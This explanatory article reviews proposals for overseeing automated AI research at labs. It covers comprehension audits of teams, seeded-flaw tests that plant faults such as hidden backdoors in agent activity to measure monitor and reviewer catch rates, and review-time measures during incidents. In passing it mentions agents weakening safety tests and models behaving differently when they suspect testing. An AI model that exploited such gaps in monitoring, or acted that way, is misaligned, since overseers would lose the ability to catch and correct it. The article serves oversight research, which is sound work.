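*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes a formal test of whether people at a lab understand its work. An outside auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to how the lab trains its models, and the people responsible would have to explain it. If they couldn't, the lab would have to pause development of that work and the release of anything that depended on it.

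The proposal responds to signs that reviewers' attention is spread thinly. An accompanying analysis of open-source AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub found that the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. If total code grew as much as the typical contributor's, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Comments are a rough measure of attention, though, since better code needs fewer of them, and open-source projects may differ from labs. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

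An audit would resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. The contributors would get little notice, so they couldn't cram, and the meeting might last up to 90 minutes. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, but would only need to be familiar with the results. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

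The test applies to the team as a whole, so each important question needs at least one member who can answer it. Auditors also look for evidence that this person understood the matter when the team approved the work.

| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a non-critical part | A deadline for fixing it |
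| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding | A pause until the team fixes it |

Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

The number of audits needed can be calculated in the same way as the number of transcripts to sample. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the lab would need 90 audits for the same chance. Audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss one team that has lost track of a dangerous project, unless the auditors had a reason to pick that team.

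No lab has tried these audits, and the grading rules are immature by the proposal's own account. Few people outside the labs have the expertise to conduct them, and an auditor who depends on a lab for access or income has a reason to pass a doubtful team. A pause can set a lab back even when the work is sound, so a lab under pressure from rivals might lower the standard. The proposal suggests starting with a pilot without binding pauses, which would test the questions and grades but not whether a lab would stop.

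Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee that people will find what is wrong with it. A team could explain the design of a training program perfectly and still miss one line that an agent had altered to weaken a safety test. Comprehension audits would show whether people are able to review the work, but to find out whether they catch faults, a lab has to deliberately insert some into the work they review.

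### Planting faults to test reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues propose a seeded-flaw test, in which a lab plants known faults in its agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. The lab then counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

Airports and medical laboratories already do something similar. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners notice them. American clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples, and they face sanctions if they don't. Both tests take place during normal work, so they measure everyday attention better than a separate exam would.

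Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on the automated part of the process. It planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex would miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no comparable test of the human reviewers has been published, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work. The 90% human catch rate in the formula is therefore a guess, as any other figure would be.

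A test needs enough planted faults to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a lab plants 50 and catches 31, its catch rate is 62%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 500 faults, the margin would be about 4 points. The lab should also record the stage at which it missed each fault. Of 100 faults planted in the hypothetical lab, the monitor would read 95 and flag about 86, the filters would pass on about 68, and people would recognise about 62.

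A test of the whole system might reveal little about its human reviewers. On Anthropic's numbers, if the company planted 500 faults and its monitor flagged them all, but the filters then chose among the flags at random, there would be only about a 22% chance that even one reached a human reader. To measure human performance, the company would have to add some faults directly to the 50 transcripts that people read each week. Adding five a week would take up a tenth of the reviewers' reading and give 50 results in ten weeks.

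These tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people and models both tend to behave differently when they suspect a test. A lab can also plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of. A high score is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new kind of misbehaviour, but a low score would be stronger evidence that they miss faults.

### How quickly people respond

The formula counts a fault as caught even if the reviewer recognises it after the damage is done. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, time-to-review-and-patch, which adds up the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix.

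In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the total was 2 hours and 48 minutes, and 89% of it came after a person started looking, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. Giving the reviewer the authority and tools to stop the run immediately might have helped a lot, if the reviewer was confident enough to use them.

An incident can also produce far more flags than people usually read. In the earlier example, the backlog of 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. If the agents keep running and the incident adds more than 50 flags a week, the backlog never clears. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a government could treat a sharp rise in review time as a warning that it may need to intervene.

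A lab can add reviewers in an emergency. Anthropic's staff do 50 reviews a week in normal times, which may not be the most they could do. At ten minutes each, 5,000 flags take about 833 hours, so 21 people could clear them in a week. Even at an hour each, 125 people could do it, and a large lab has many more technical staff than that. Pistillo and colleagues accept that labs could probably speed up, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident.

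The reply is convincing about whether the flags can be read, but less so about whether they would be judged well, because engineers moved from other work may not know what a harmless flag looks like. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 flags are real problems. Regular reviewers who recognise 90% of these would miss 50, while newcomers who recognise 60% would miss 200. A week is also too slow if an agent can do serious damage in an hour. The lab would then do better to stop the suspect agents first and read the transcripts afterwards, which requires someone with the authority to interrupt valuable work before knowing whether the alarm is real.
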